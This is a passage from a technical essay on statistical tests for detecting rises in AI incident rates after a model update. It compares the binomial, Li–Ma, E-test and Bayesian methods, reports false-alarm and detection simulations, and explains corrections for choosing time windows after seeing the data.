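| 12 in 12 months | 2.11 | 0.030 | 1.88 |
| 50 in 50 months | 2.22 | 0.021 | 2.02 |
| Known exactly | 2.26 | 0.019 | 2.08 |

If the baseline is a single earlier month, a rise from one incident to four is almost no evidence that the rate has changed. A year of records provides most of the benefit of knowing the baseline rate exactly. Going further back helps less, and the older months may come from a different model or group of users.

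### No earlier incidents

For the most serious kinds of incident, the baseline count is often zero. The simple ratio is then undefined because it divides by zero. The exact Poisson test with b fixed at zero also fails, because it gives p = 0 for a single incident, which would mean that incidents were impossible under the old rate. Five months without an incident don't show that the rate was zero, since a process that averages 0.6 incidents a month has a 5% chance of producing none in that time.

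The binomial test handles this case without any adjustment. If all n incidents fall in the new period, the p-value is

p = (1/(1 + τ))ⁿ

If the baseline period had no incidents and the new period has n, p is 2⁻ⁿ when exposure is equal. Four incidents give p = 0.0625 and five give 0.031, so five are needed for significance at the 5% level. Most people would probably be alarmed well before that. With five incident-free months before a one-month new period, p is 6⁻ⁿ, and two incidents are enough (0.028). A single incident reaches 5% only after 19 incident-free months of equal use, because one incident somewhere in twenty months has a one-in-twenty chance of falling in the last month.

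The original example from 1940, described in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004), has a count as its baseline. A buyer of clover seed is worried about dodder, a weed. A 100-gram sample drawn before shipping contains no dodder seeds, and one of the same size drawn on arrival contains three. The binomial p-value is 0.125 for a test of an increase and 0.25 for the two-sided test that the paper reports, so the buyer has little evidence that the shipment contained more dodder on arrival than before shipping.

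The Li–Ma formula is also defined when m = 0, because m ln m approaches zero as m does. It then reduces to Z = √(2n ln(1 + τ)), and with equal exposure, two incidents are enough for significance at the 5% level (Z = 1.67). This is too lenient, because if the true mean is about 1.25 incidents per period, the chance of a period with no incidents followed by one with two or more is about 10%.

Some analysts replace a baseline count of zero with 0.5. Gu, Ng and colleagues do this in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* for tests based on the logarithm of the ratio of the counts, where it works tolerably. Three incidents after none then give 1.17 standard deviations, or p = 0.12, close to the binomial 1/8. The same substitution makes the simple ratio computable but doesn't correct its underlying flaw, and the result is 3.5 standard deviations.

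### The dispute over conditioning

Statisticians disagree about whether the test should take the total as given. The argument for doing so is that the total carries no information about the ratio of the two rates. For example, you can't tell from a total of nine incidents in six months whether the last month had more than its share. Conditioning on the total also guarantees that a binomial test at 5% raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time overall, whatever the true rate is, because that limit holds for every possible total.

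The argument against conditioning is that the developer fixed the lengths of the periods, not the total of nine incidents. Conditioning also restricts the test to a few possible results, which makes it conservative. With equal exposure and a total of four or fewer, the test can never reach significance at the 5% level, even if every incident is in the new period. With τ = 5 and a total of nine, four incidents in the new month are just enough for significance, and the false-alarm probability at that total is 4.8%. With a total of ten, five are needed, and the probability drops to 1.5%. Averaged over the possible totals, the false-alarm rate is well below 5%, and the test misses some real rises that a less conservative one would catch.

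The mid-p version is the simplest remedy. As in the single-count case, it includes only half the probability of the observed result. In the running example, the probability of four or more incidents in the last month is 0.048 and that of five or more is 0.009, so the mid-p-value is their average, 0.028. However, this version no longer guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays within the chosen significance level. With equal exposure, four incidents after none have a mid-p-value of 0.031 and raise an alarm, but this result occurs in 6.25% of pairs of periods with the same underlying rate and four incidents in total.

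Unconditional tests drop the conditioning altogether. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's version, the E-test, has three steps:

1. Divide the difference between the two observed rates by its estimated standard deviation.
2. Estimate the common rate from the pooled data (1.5 a month in the running case).
3. Treat that rate as the true one, and add up the probabilities of all pairs of counts with a standardised difference at least as large as the observed one.

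This gives p = 0.027 for the running case and a two-sided p of 0.088, instead of 0.25, for the clover seed. The two clover values differ so much because the chance of a clean sample followed by one with three or more dodder seeds is at most 4.5%, whatever the true rate. The conditional test doesn't reflect this limit because it is calculated only over pairs of samples with three dodder seeds in total.

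The E-test has no strict guarantee either, because the third step relies on an estimated rate. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson calculated that the test's false-alarm rate seldom exceeds the nominal level, and then only by a negligible amount. The test needs a double sum over possible counts, which used to be a practical objection, but statsmodels, a standard Python statistics library, now includes it. *Frequentist Hypothesis Testing with Background Uncertainty* describes another method, by Robert Cousins, which constructs confidence intervals for the ratio of two rates from the full joint distribution. These intervals are shorter than the binomial ones, but Cousins and his later co-authors still used the standard binomial test in their comparison. They noted that the alternative remained controversial because many statisticians consider conditioning important.

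Another option works on a pocket calculator. It is the two-count version of the square-root formula from the previous section:

Z = 2[√(n + 3/8) − √((m + 3/8)/τ)] / √(1 + 1/τ)

The 3/8 makes the result closer to normally distributed at small counts. Gu and colleagues found this formula the most reliable of the five normal approximations they compared. The formula gives 1.93 for the running case.

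The table compares these methods on the running case and on a clean baseline period with equal exposure.

| Method | Running case p | As Z | Incidents needed to pass 5% after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li–Ma formula | 0.026 | 1.95 | 2 |
| Square-root formula | 0.027 | 1.93 | 3 |
| E-test | 0.027 | 1.92 | 3 |
| Mid-p binomial | 0.028 | 1.90 | 4 |
| Conditional binomial | 0.048 | 1.66 | 5 |

For the running case, four methods with quite different derivations give p-values just under 0.03, while the conditional test gives 0.048, which is plausibly somewhat too high. The four methods no longer give similar p-values when the baseline is zero.

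The E-test needs modestly less observation time than the conditional test. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson calculate how many periods of observation each test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the 5% level. To distinguish a rate of 1.5 from one of 0.5, the conditional test needs 14 periods on each side and the E-test needs 12. In an example with two fleets of aircraft and a doubled failure rate, the E-test needs about 7% fewer flying hours. A developer who would withdraw a model after an alarm can reasonably accept the longer observation time in exchange for a guaranteed false-alarm rate, but one who only wants to decide which logs to read has less reason to. Either way, the developer has to choose the test before seeing the counts, since otherwise they could choose whether the running case passes a 3% cutoff.

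### Bayesian treatments

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the rate has risen, which a p-value does not. It needs a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believed about the rates before counting.

Nosek and Nosková (2016), in *On Bayesian analysis of on-off measurements*, start from independent priors for the two rates and update each with its own count. They then calculate the probability that the new rate is no higher than the old one. The answer is an incomplete beta function, a standard function available in spreadsheets. For the running case it depends on the prior as follows:

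- If all rates are equally likely beforehand (a flat prior), the probability of no rise is 1.5%.
- If all orders of magnitude are equally likely (a scale-invariant prior), it is 3.1%.
- With Jeffreys' prior, a compromise that does not depend on the units or scale chosen for the rate, it is 2.2%.

Combining a scale-invariant prior for the new rate with a flat prior for the old rate gives 4.8%, which is exactly the binomial p-value.

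Cousins and colleagues prove a related identity that explains why the binomial test is cautious. Updating a flat prior for the baseline b with the m earlier incidents gives a distribution proportional to b^m e^(−τb). The exact Poisson p-value depends on b, and its average over this distribution equals the binomial p-value.

The proof goes through a waiting time. Averaging the Poisson probability of j incidents over that distribution gives

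(j + m)!/(j! m!) × (1/(1 + τ))^j × (τ/(1 + τ))^(m+1)

Suppose each incident in a sequence belongs to the new period with probability 1/(1 + τ) and otherwise to the baseline. The expression is the probability that exactly j new-period incidents arrive before baseline incident number m + 1. In the running case, the averaged p-value is therefore the probability that at least four new incidents arrive before the sixth baseline incident. This happens if and only if at least four of the first nine incidents are new, because then at most five are from the baseline. The probability of that is the binomial p-value.

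The averaging distribution has a mean of (m + 1)/τ, which is 1.2 incidents a month rather than 1.0, so the binomial test in effect adds one incident to the earlier record. *Objective Bayesian analysis of “on/off” measurements* (Casadei, 2014) averages in the same way but uses Jeffreys' prior, which adds only half an incident and gives a p-value of 0.039 for the running case.

These averaged p-values are hybrids, but they still measure how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed. In *Significance in gamma-ray astronomy*, Gillessen and Harney instead calculate the posterior probability that a source exists and convert it to standard deviations. Their result matches the Li–Ma formula when the counts are large and the source is weak, but they stress that the two numbers mean different things even when they agree.

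At very small counts, the result can depend heavily on the choice of prior. *On the On-Off Problem* (2015) describes a two-step analysis that first calculates the probability that the background alone explains the counts, then estimates the size of any excess. Casadei objects to Knoetig's 2014 method of this kind because it assumes that zero counts in both periods leave the probability of a source unchanged. Casadei argues that an empty observation of the target should, if anything, make a source less likely. Nosek and Nosková also reject the assumption, but their formula makes a source more likely when the baseline is the longer period. With no incidents in a five-month baseline and none in the sixth month, Jeffreys' prior gives a 73% probability that the rate has risen, and the flat prior gives 83%.

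This happens because five clean months push the estimate of the old rate closer to zero than one clean month pushes the estimate of the new one. The mathematics is correct, but no regulator should act on the result. Using independent priors means treating the model before and after the update as two unrelated systems, with no chance that their rates are exactly the same. But many updates probably leave the rate of a given kind of incident almost unchanged.

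Putting that belief into the prior greatly changes the result for the running case. Suppose nine updates in ten leave the rate exactly as it was. The last month's share of the nine incidents is at most 6.7 times as likely under a changed rate as under an unchanged one, where 6.7 is the likelihood ratio behind the Li–Ma formula. The odds in favour of no change therefore fall from 9 to 1 to, at the lowest, 9 to 6.7, so the probability that the update left the rate unchanged is still at least 57%.

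## Simulations of how often each formula raises a false alarm

The formulas give the running case between 1.66 and 3.00 standard deviations. Each threshold implies a false-alarm rate, which we can check by generating many pairs of counts, using one fixed true incident rate for both periods, and recording how often each formula passes its threshold. Every alarm is false because the true rate hasn't changed. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a correct formula would raise an alarm in 0.135% of comparisons.

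Random sampling works badly for strict thresholds. In 100,000 simulated comparisons with no real rise in the incident rate, a correct formula would exceed three standard deviations about 135 times, but it would probably never exceed five. When counts are small, we can instead add up the exact Poisson probabilities of all the counts that raise an alarm.

### Three standard deviations with a known baseline

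The table does this for a known baseline and a threshold of three standard deviations. Both false-alarm columns should read 0.135%.

| Baseline | Ratio: alarm at | Ratio: false alarms | Likelihood formula: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.47% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.4% | 0.18% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.45% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 12 | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.35% | 0.16% |
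| 100 | 130 | 0.23% | 0.13% |

The simple ratio raises too many false alarms in every row. It is worst near a baseline of one, where its false alarm rate is 14 times the intended rate. If a team tracks 50 kinds of incident, each with a baseline of one a month, it would expect about one false alarm a month from the ratio, compared with about one every 15 months from a correct formula with the same threshold. The likelihood formula's false alarm rate stays close to the intended rate or below it.

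The ratio's false-alarm rate also depends on whether a count exactly on the limit raises an alarm, which few people write down. With a baseline of one, four incidents are exactly three standard deviations above it. If the rule requires more than three standard deviations, it takes five incidents to raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate drops from 1.9% to 0.37%. *A Primer on the Poisson Distribution*, a guide from the standards organisation ASTM, has an example with the same ambiguity, in which a mean of four blemishes gives a control limit of exactly ten. Chance produces ten or more blemishes 0.81% of the time, and more than ten 0.28% of the time.

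### When both counts vary

Li and Ma used simulations to test three formulas for comparing two counts. They chose an expected baseline count and an exposure ratio between 0.1 and 10, drew about 100,000 pairs of counts for each setting, and compared the resulting significances with a normal curve. One formula estimates the variance of each count separately and divides the excess by √(n + m/τ²). Its significances were too low when the baseline period was the longer of the two and too high when it was the shorter. With a long baseline, most of the estimated variance comes from n, so a chance excess also inflates the denominator. The pooled formula from the previous section did better, and the likelihood formula now named after Li and Ma matched the normal curve best.

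They described the match as reasonable when both counts exceed about ten. The counts in the running case are four and five, so their simulations don't show whether its result of 1.95 is accurate.

Cousins and colleagues covered smaller counts and calculated the false-alarm rates directly instead of sampling. They used a 50-by-50 grid of exposure ratios and true baselines, with thresholds of 1.28, 3 and 5 standard deviations. At each grid point they added up the probabilities of all pairs of counts that passed the threshold, then converted the total back into standard deviations. The binomial test never raised more false alarms than its threshold allowed, as the theory guarantees, and at small counts it raised far fewer. The Li–Ma formula raised slightly too many false alarms over much of the grid, and overstated Z by at most about half a unit.

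An error of half a unit in the significance matters more at strict thresholds. If a reported 3 is really 2.5, false alarms are about five times as common as they should be, and if a reported 5 is really 4.5, they are about twelve times as common. Half a unit is the worst case, however. With a true baseline of 100 and equal exposure, a Li–Ma threshold of 5 was really 4.99.

A method popular in particle physics did much worse. It averages the exact Poisson p-value over a normal curve centred on the estimated baseline. With the same baseline of 100, its threshold of Z = 5 was really 4.2, so it raised nearly 50 times as many false alarms as it should have. When the baseline period was very short, it overstated Z by up to 2.

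In *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis*, Babenov and Satunin (2026) used the running case's exposure ratio of five and simulated 100,000 pairs of counts for each true baseline from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.1. The Li–Ma false-alarm rate was very close to the intended 5% for baselines above 2.5, but rose towards 8% for baselines below about 0.5. The Bayesian test with Jeffreys' prior behaved similarly. For baselines below two, the flat prior raised too many false alarms and the scale-invariant prior raised too few.

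The extra Li–Ma alarms come mainly from incidents that follow five clean months. A single incident then gives a Li–Ma significance of 1.89, enough to pass the 5% threshold. If the true rate is 0.2 a month, the chance of five clean months is 37%, and the chance of at least one incident in the next month is 18%. This sequence alone produces a false alarm 6.7% of the time, out of a total false alarm rate of 7.3%. The Li–Ma formula is therefore too lenient for the rarest and most serious incidents.

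The next table lists every possible pair of counts for the running case's design, with a true rate of one incident a month, five months of baseline and one new month. The first two formulas don't work when the baseline has no incidents, so any incident in the new month then counts as an alarm for them.

| Formula | False alarms at the 5% threshold | False alarms at Z = 3 (should be 0.135%) |
|---|---|---|
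| Simple ratio | 11.9% | 3.9% |
| Exact Poisson test, estimated b taken as known | 5.2% | 0.93% |
| Li–Ma formula | 4.1% | 0.17% |
| Mid-p binomial | 3.9% | 0.07% |
| Conditional binomial | 2.2% | 0.04% |

With an estimated baseline, the ratio's three-standard-deviation rule raises 29 times as many false alarms as it should, twice as many as with a known baseline of one. The exact Poisson test's false alarm rate is about right at the 5% level, but only because whole-number counts lower it about as much as ignoring the uncertainty in the baseline raises it. At three standard deviations, ignoring that uncertainty has the larger effect, and the test raises seven times as many false alarms as it should.

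Cousins and colleagues recommend the binomial test for general use, with the Li–Ma formula calculated alongside it. Vianello (2018), in *Significance of an Excess in a Counting Experiment*, ran a million simulations per setting and prefers the Li–Ma formula because the binomial test is too conservative when the baseline is small. Their results agree fairly well, but the researchers disagree about whether too many false alarms are worse than too few. Cousins and colleagues say the usual view is that too many are worse.

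The same problem occurs in other fields. *Evaluation of Eight Decision Rules for Low-Level Radioactivity Counting* (Strom and Maclellan, 2001) found that a traditional laboratory rule for comparing a sample with a blank counted for the same time does not adequately allow for whole-number counts, and that its false-alarm rate can exceed the nominal rate by a significant amount. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) compares tests for two groups with a fixed number of trials each, which is similar to running a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on two versions of a model. Several approximate tests raised substantially too many false alarms, and one still did so with 10,000 trials when the groups were unequal. For users who can accept a slight excess, the paper recommends a mid-p test, which had the smallest excess of the approximate tests it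 compared.

### Ten cases and the shortcuts that fail

Cousins and colleagues also applied more than a dozen formulas to ten pairs of counts, most of them from published physics and astronomy results, and used the binomial test as the reference. Five of the pairs show most of the problems with the formulas. The column headings give the new count, the baseline count and τ.

| Formula | 4, 5, τ = 5 | 17, 40, τ = 10.6 | 67, 15, τ = 0.5 | 200, 10, τ = 0.1 | 523, 2327, τ = 6 |
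|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional binomial | 1.66 | 4.46 | 2.89 | 2.20 | 5.93 |
| Li–Ma | 1.95 | 4.57 | 3.04 | 2.38 | 5.95 |
| Square-root formula | 1.93 | 4.22 | 3.07 | 2.39 | 5.86 |
| Pooled normal formula | 2.24 | 5.67 | 2.89 | 2.18 | 6.16 |
| Poisson averaged over a normal curve | 1.88 | 4.55 | 3.44 | 2.90 | 5.93 |
| Exact Poisson, b taken as known | 2.08 | 4.87 | 5.76 | 8.76 | 6.44 |
| Exact Poisson, b raised by one standard deviation | 1.56 | 4.47 | 4.24 | 5.51 | 6.01 |
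| Simple ratio, s/√b | 3.00 | 6.77 | 6.76 | 10.00 | 6.82 |
| s/√n | 1.50 | 3.20 | 4.52 | 7.07 | 5.88 |

The simple ratio is higher than the binomial result in all ten cases, and by more than 0.5 in nine of them. The Li–Ma result is never more than 0.3 above the binomial result.

The fourth case is the pilot and launch from the previous section. Scaling up the pilot's ten incidents gives a prediction of 100 for the launch, but a count of ten has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the prediction could easily be off by 32. The simple ratio ignores this error and allows only for the variation of the launch count around 100, which has a standard deviation of 10. The binomial result corresponds to p = 0.014, which is some evidence of a rise, but much weaker evidence than the ratio implies.

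Raising the baseline by one standard deviation before running the exact Poisson test works for some of the cases, but it still gives 5.51 for the pilot and launch and is slightly too cautious for the running case. The pooled formula works well for the pilot and launch but overstates the significance of the case with 17 incidents by more than one unit. Dividing by √n gives errors in both directions. Cousins and colleagues conclude that most bad approximations overstate the significance, so an analyst who picks a shortcut at random will probably raise too many alarms.

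### When the amount of use is uncertain

The results so far assume that the exposure ratio is known exactly. A developer who estimates use from incomplete logs knows it only approximately, and if the true ratio is lower than assumed, every formula above overstates the evidence.

Vianello's simplest check is to raise the expected baseline by a fixed percentage and see whether the conclusion still holds. In the running case, if use in the month after the update was 10% higher than in each earlier month, the binomial p-value rises from 0.048 to 0.062. The strength of the evidence barely changes, but the original p-value was so close to 0.05 that even 2% more use takes it above that cutoff.

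It is more careful to treat the error in the exposure ratio as random, as Spengler (2015) did in *Significance in Gamma Ray Astronomy with Systematic Errors*. He simulated data with no real source, an expected baseline count of 500 and an exposure ratio of five. When the ratio was exact, the Li–Ma significances had a standard deviation of one, as they should. When the ratio had an error of 8% or 15%, the significances spread out further, so large values became more common.

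To decide whether the error matters, compare its effect with ordinary chance variation. If the exposure ratio has a relative error f, the expected count has an error of about f × m/τ. Chance variation in the excess is about √(m(1 + τ))/τ. Dividing the first by the second gives

Ξ = f √(m/(1 + τ))

which is Spengler's criterion rewritten in terms of τ. In the simulations the Li–Ma formula was reliable when Ξ was below about 0.1. The two errors are independent, so the significances have a standard deviation of about √(1 + Ξ²). For Spengler's example this is 1.24 with an 8% error and 1.70 with a 15% error. A three-standard-deviation rule would then raise a false alarm about 0.8% or 3.8% of the time, instead of 0.135%.

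The criterion contains m, so uncertainty about use matters more when incidents are common. With 500 baseline incidents and τ = 5, a developer needs to know relative use to within about 1%. With five baseline incidents, the same criterion allows an error of about 11%, because a moderate error in use adds little to the large chance variation. The figure for five incidents is an extrapolation, since Spengler tested only baseline counts of 100 to 10,000 and errors up to 15%.

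Spengler also modified the Li–Ma formula. With α = 1/τ and σ the standard deviation of its error,

Z = √(Z_LM(α*)² + ((α* − α)/σ)²)

Here Z_LM(α*) is the ordinary Li–Ma significance with α* in place of α, where α* is the value that best fits the incident counts and the estimated exposure ratio if the rate has not risen. The second term is a penalty for the distance between α* and the estimated ratio. With a 15% error in that estimate, the significance in the running case drops only from 1.95 to 1.91. But for 130 incidents in the new month after 500 in the previous five, it drops from 2.60 to 1.55 and is no longer significant at 5%.

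Gamma-ray astronomers have used this correction on real telescope data, for example in *Background Systematic Studies in VERITAS Data* (2017). *Adding a systematic uncertainty to the signal estimation in the on/off-zone measurements* (2013) tested an earlier version in simulations with an expected background of 270 and a 3% error, and the significances followed a nearly normal distribution.

In one of Vianello's two worked examples, allowing for a 10% error in the exposure ratio lowers the significance of a simulated gamma-ray burst from 5.7 standard deviations to 4.9. In the other, allowing for a 15% error lowers the significance of a simulated source in an image from 6.6 to 3, even though that calculation assumes ten times as much background data. More background data reduces the chance variation in m but not the error in the exposure ratio. A developer with poor usage figures would therefore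 gain more from fixing them than from retrieving another year of incident records.

### Missed rises

We also need to know how often each rule misses a real rise, because a rule that never raised an alarm would have no false alarms. As the first section showed, a rule that raises an alarm at four incidents, with a known baseline of one, usually misses a doubling or tripling of the rate in the first month. The rate has to rise to 3.7 times its old value for an even chance of an alarm, and to nearly eight times for a 95% chance.

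Radiation laboratories routinely calculate this kind of figure. EPA's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2004), a chapter in a US manual for such laboratories, sets one limit for false alarms and another for missed detections. In its example, the expected background is 54 counts. An excess of 14.8 counts raises the alarm, but the true excess must be 32.3, a rise of 60%, before the laboratory can expect to detect it 95% of the time. The 60% figure is more useful to a regulator who hears that a developer "found no significant increase".

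Watching for longer helps a lot. The table uses the exact Poisson test at the 5% level, run once at the end of the period, with a known baseline of one incident a month.

| Months watched | Alarm at | False alarms | Doubled rate detected | Tripled rate detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% | 35% |
| 3 | 7 | 3.4% | 39% | 79% |
| 6 | 11 | 4.3% | 65% | 97% |
| 12 | 19 | 3.7% | 87% | over 99% |

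A stricter threshold makes detection much harder. Vianello calculated how large an effect must be to reach five standard deviations, the particle physicists' threshold for a discovery, when the baseline is known to be two. For a 50% chance of reaching it, the expected excess must be 10.7, so the rate must be more than six times the old one. For a 90% chance, the rate must be almost nine times the old one. A developer who used this threshold would miss most rises that matter.

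When the baseline is estimated from five months of data rather than known, the binomial test at the 5% level detects a tripled rate in the first month 30% of the time. The Li–Ma formula detects it 38% of the time and the simple ratio 54%. The Li–Ma formula has a higher detection rate than the exact test with a known baseline (35%), despite having less information, because it raises more than twice as many false alarms (4.1% against 1.9%).

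*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) avoids this problem by plotting missed rises against false alarms for each test, so that a test doesn't look better just because its threshold is looser. The binomial test does better in such a comparison. If we set its nominal threshold to 10%, its actual false-alarm rate in the running case's design is 5.1%, and it detects a tripled rate 44% of the time. The exact Poisson test that treats the estimated baseline as known has almost the same false-alarm rate (5.2%) and detects a tripled rate 42% of the time. The binomial test's poor detection rate at a nominal 5% therefore comes mostly from its strict cutoff. However, a nominal 10% guarantees only that the false-alarm rate stays below 10%. The actual false-alarm rate depends on the true incident rate, which is unknown.

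A more cautious test misses more real changes. This difference shrinks as counts grow, but at strict thresholds it is still noticeable with counts in the tens. *Statistical methods on detecting differentially expressed genes for RNA-seq data* simulated pairs of gene-activity counts with equal exposure and a threshold of 0.1%. When the mean rose from 10 to 30, the likelihood-ratio test behind the Li–Ma formula detected the change 48% of the time and the conditional test 41%. With no change, the false-alarm rate was 0.13% for the likelihood-ratio test and 0.04% for the conditional test.

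Babenov and Satunin recommend Jeffreys' prior for baselines below 40 because it missed fewer real signals than the Li–Ma formula in their simulations. The difference was at most about two percentage points. Some of it may come from a slightly looser cutoff, since Jeffreys' prior gives a smaller probability for the running case (2.2%, against 2.6% for Li–Ma).

Planning formulas can overstate the power of these tests. For a tripled rate, a five-month baseline and one new month, the formula s/√(b + σ_b²), where σ_b is the uncertainty in the baseline, predicts a significance of 1.83, which would pass the 5% threshold. *Discovery sensitivity for a counting experiment with background uncertainty* (Cowan, 2012) shows with simulations that this formula severely overestimates the expected significance when the baseline is low. A replacement in the same note, which puts expected counts into the Li–Ma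 formula, agreed much better with the simulations and gives 1.41 for the same plan. With one month of data, the developer can expect to miss a tripled rate more often than not. The expected significance would reach the 5% threshold only with about six weeks of data after the update.

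## Choosing the time window after seeing the data, and checking repeatedly

The false-alarm rates so far assume that the developer chose the month before looking at the counts. In the running case, the date of the update determined the month. Suppose there was no update, and the developer looks through six months of records, sees that one month has four of the nine incidents, and tests it against the other five months. The conditional binomial test still gives p = 0.048, but that is the probability that a month chosen in advance has four or more of the nine incidents. The developer would have tested any month that looked bad, so the relevant probability is that at least one of the six months has that many.

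### The worst of six months

If the rate is constant and use is the same each month, each of the nine incidents is equally likely to fall in any of the six months. There are therefore 6⁹ = 10,077,696 equally likely arrangements.

A named month has four or more incidents in 483,946 of them, which is 4.8%. This is the same binomial sum as before. Multiplying by six gives 2,903,676, but this counts an arrangement twice if two of its months have four or more incidents. For a given pair of months, there are 2,520 arrangements with four incidents in each and one elsewhere, and 252 with five in one and four in the other. With 15 pairs, that makes 41,580 arrangements to subtract. Three such months would need twelve incidents, so there is nothing further to correct. The result is

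(2,903,676 − 41,580) / 10,077,696 = 0.284

If the incident rate hasn't changed, more than a quarter of six-month records with nine incidents will contain a month this bad. Correcting for choosing the month after seeing the data lowers the significance from 1.66 to 0.57 standard deviations.

A better single-window formula would not help. With nine incidents in six equal months, every formula in the earlier sections gives a higher significance to a month with more incidents. If a month needs four incidents to pass the cutoff, 28% of such records will produce a false alarm, whether the formula is the simple ratio or an exact test. The worst month would need six of the nine incidents to be significant at the 5% level (p = 0.007), because some month has five or more in 5.4% of such records.

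Using an update's date to set the window protects against this only if updates are rare. If the developer ships an update every month, every bad month follows an update, and blaming the latest one is the same as picking the worst month. The surest protection is to fix the window in advance, as OpenAI did for its measurements of ChatGPT traffic. A developer who has already spotted a bad month can use it to choose what to test, then run the test only on later months, which statisticians call data splitting. The test leaves out the four incidents that raised the suspicion, but its p-value is valid.

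### Correcting for a known number of looks

If an analyst makes M independent comparisons and nothing has changed, the probability that none of them gives a p-value as small as p is (1 − p)^M. The corrected p-value is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^M

Li and Ma give the complement, (1 − p)^M, as the "confidence level" of a source found after M observations. The correction is right, but they again describe the result as the probability that the source is real, which is the misreading of p-values discussed in the first section. They also criticise an earlier formula, one minus M times a likelihood ratio, which could give a negative confidence level when M was large.

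For the worst of six months, the correction gives 1 − 0.952⁶ = 0.256, a little below the exact 0.284, because the months are not independent. With the total fixed at nine, a month with few incidents leaves more for the others. Multiplying p by M, the Bonferroni correction, gives 0.288, which is slightly too high. Bonferroni never understates the corrected p-value, however the comparisons depend on each other. For that reason, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, consider it the more widely usable of the two, although it can be far too cautious when the comparisons overlap.

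An analyst can also make the correction in advance by lowering the cutoff. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% requires p below about 0.0085 (Z = 2.39) for each of six comparisons, or below about 0.0043 (Z = 2.63) for each of twelve.

*Testing time variability of gamma-ray flux* computes a significance for each of 29 observations of one source, compared with the source's average activity, and tests whether the 29 values are more spread out than a normal distribution would predict. This uses all the observations together, so there is no need to pick out a single period. A developer could do the same with monthly counts to find out whether the rate has varied at all, although with nine incidents in six months the test would detect only very large variation.

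### Sliding windows and the look-elsewhere effect

An analyst might find four incidents between the 12th of one month and the 11th of the next just as alarming as four in a calendar month. A thirty-day window can start on any day, and neighbouring windows share most of their incidents, so we can't treat the windows as independent comparisons or simply count them.

A scan statistic is the largest count in any position of a sliding window. Joseph Naus worked out its distribution in the 1960s for incidents scattered at random over a fixed period. If there are N incidents and the window covers a fraction w of the period, the probability that some position contains at least k is

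(k/w − N − 1) × P(exactly k) + 2 × P(k or more)

where the two probabilities are binomial and refer to one window named in advance. The formula is exact if k is more than half of N and w is at most one half.

For five of nine incidents in some one-month stretch of a six-month record, the exact formula gives 20 × 0.0078 + 2 × 0.0090 = 0.174. The probability is 0.9% for a month named in advance, 5.4% for the worst calendar month and 17.4% for the worst one-month stretch. A cluster containing more than half the incidents is therefore fairly weak evidence if the analyst was free to slide the window. The exact formula doesn't cover four of nine, but the probability must be above the 28% for calendar months, because the sliding window can also line up with any calendar month.

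Martin Kulldorff later extended the method to windows of varying length and to clusters in space. His scan statistic is the largest value, across all candidate windows, of the likelihood ratio behind the Li–Ma formula. To find the p-value, the analyst scatters the same number of incidents at random many times and repeats the search each time. Each search must include every choice the analyst was free to make. The analyst then counts how often the largest ratio is at least as large as the one from the real data.

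Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. They usually search for an excess of events across a range of possible particle masses rather than a stretch of time. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) defines the trial factor as the probability of such an excess anywhere in the range divided by its probability at one fixed place. In the example with five of nine incidents, the trial factor is 6 for calendar months and about 19 for a sliding window.

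Brute-force simulation gives the right answer but needs around ten million runs to calibrate a five-standard-deviation result. Gross and Vitells need only about a hundred. Imagine plotting the test statistic, q = Z², against the position of the window. If the highest peak exceeds a level c, the curve either starts above c or crosses it from below at least once. The corrected p-value is therefore at most the single-place p-value plus the expected number of upward crossings. Crossings of a low level are common, so a few simulations are enough to count them, and a formula by the statistician Robert Davies predicts how the number falls as the level rises. For large Z, this leads to

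trial factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × R × Z

where R is the effective number of independent regions in the range. In their test example R was 5.58, so the trial factor is about 22 at three standard deviations and 36 at five. It grows with Z because the analyst also moves the window slightly to get the most out of each peak, and that matters more for a high peak.

Grosso and colleagues recount that when the ATLAS experiment announced the Higgs boson, its excess was 5.9 standard deviations at the best mass. Correcting for the range of masses searched multiplied the p-value by a trial factor of about 100, which reduced the excess to 5.1. The Gross–Vitells shortcut for this correction relies on large-count approximations, so it is unsuitable for nine incidents, but a simulation is quick with so few.

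### Categories, start dates and other choices

An analyst can also choose which incident type or developer to focus on after seeing the data. Suppose a dashboard tracks 20 types of incident, each with a known baseline of one a month, and flags any type with four or more in a month. Each type has a 1.9% chance of a false alarm each month, so at least one false alarm appears in 32% of months. The Bonferroni cutoff for 20 types is 0.0025, which raises the alarm threshold from four incidents to six. A regulator who applies the four-incident rule to one monthly count from each of 30 developers would see at least one false alarm in 44% of months.

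The start of the baseline period also affects the p-value. Suppose the five earlier incidents in the running case came in monthly counts of 2, 2, 0, 1 and 0. Against all five months, the month with four incidents has a binomial p-value of 0.048. Against only the most recent four it is 0.033, against three 0.016, against two 0.045, and against one 0.063. An analyst can find a reason for any of these baselines, for example by describing the three months as "the period since the last policy change". Choosing the three-month baseline because it gives the smallest p-value makes the evidence look three times as strong as it does against all five months.

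The correction has to include tests that weren't run but would have been if the data had been different. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) makes this point in re-examining a claimed new particle. The original claim used a trial factor of 5, whereas the comment calculates about 12. It adds that the effect of choosing those datasets and tests cannot be calculated, because outsiders don't know the analysis plan. Likewise, a developer who reports one comparison may have made only one, but an outsider can't tell what the developer would have tested if a different category had looked bad.

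"Elsewhere" has no natural limit. Grosso and colleagues point out that a student may count only the masses scanned in one analysis, while the head of a laboratory could count every analysis at every experiment, so an excess that seems noteworthy to the student may be unremarkable to the head of the laboratory. They recommend stating the search that each corrected p-value covers. For incident counts, I would expect that statement to include the categories, models, months and window lengths that the analyst was prepared to report.

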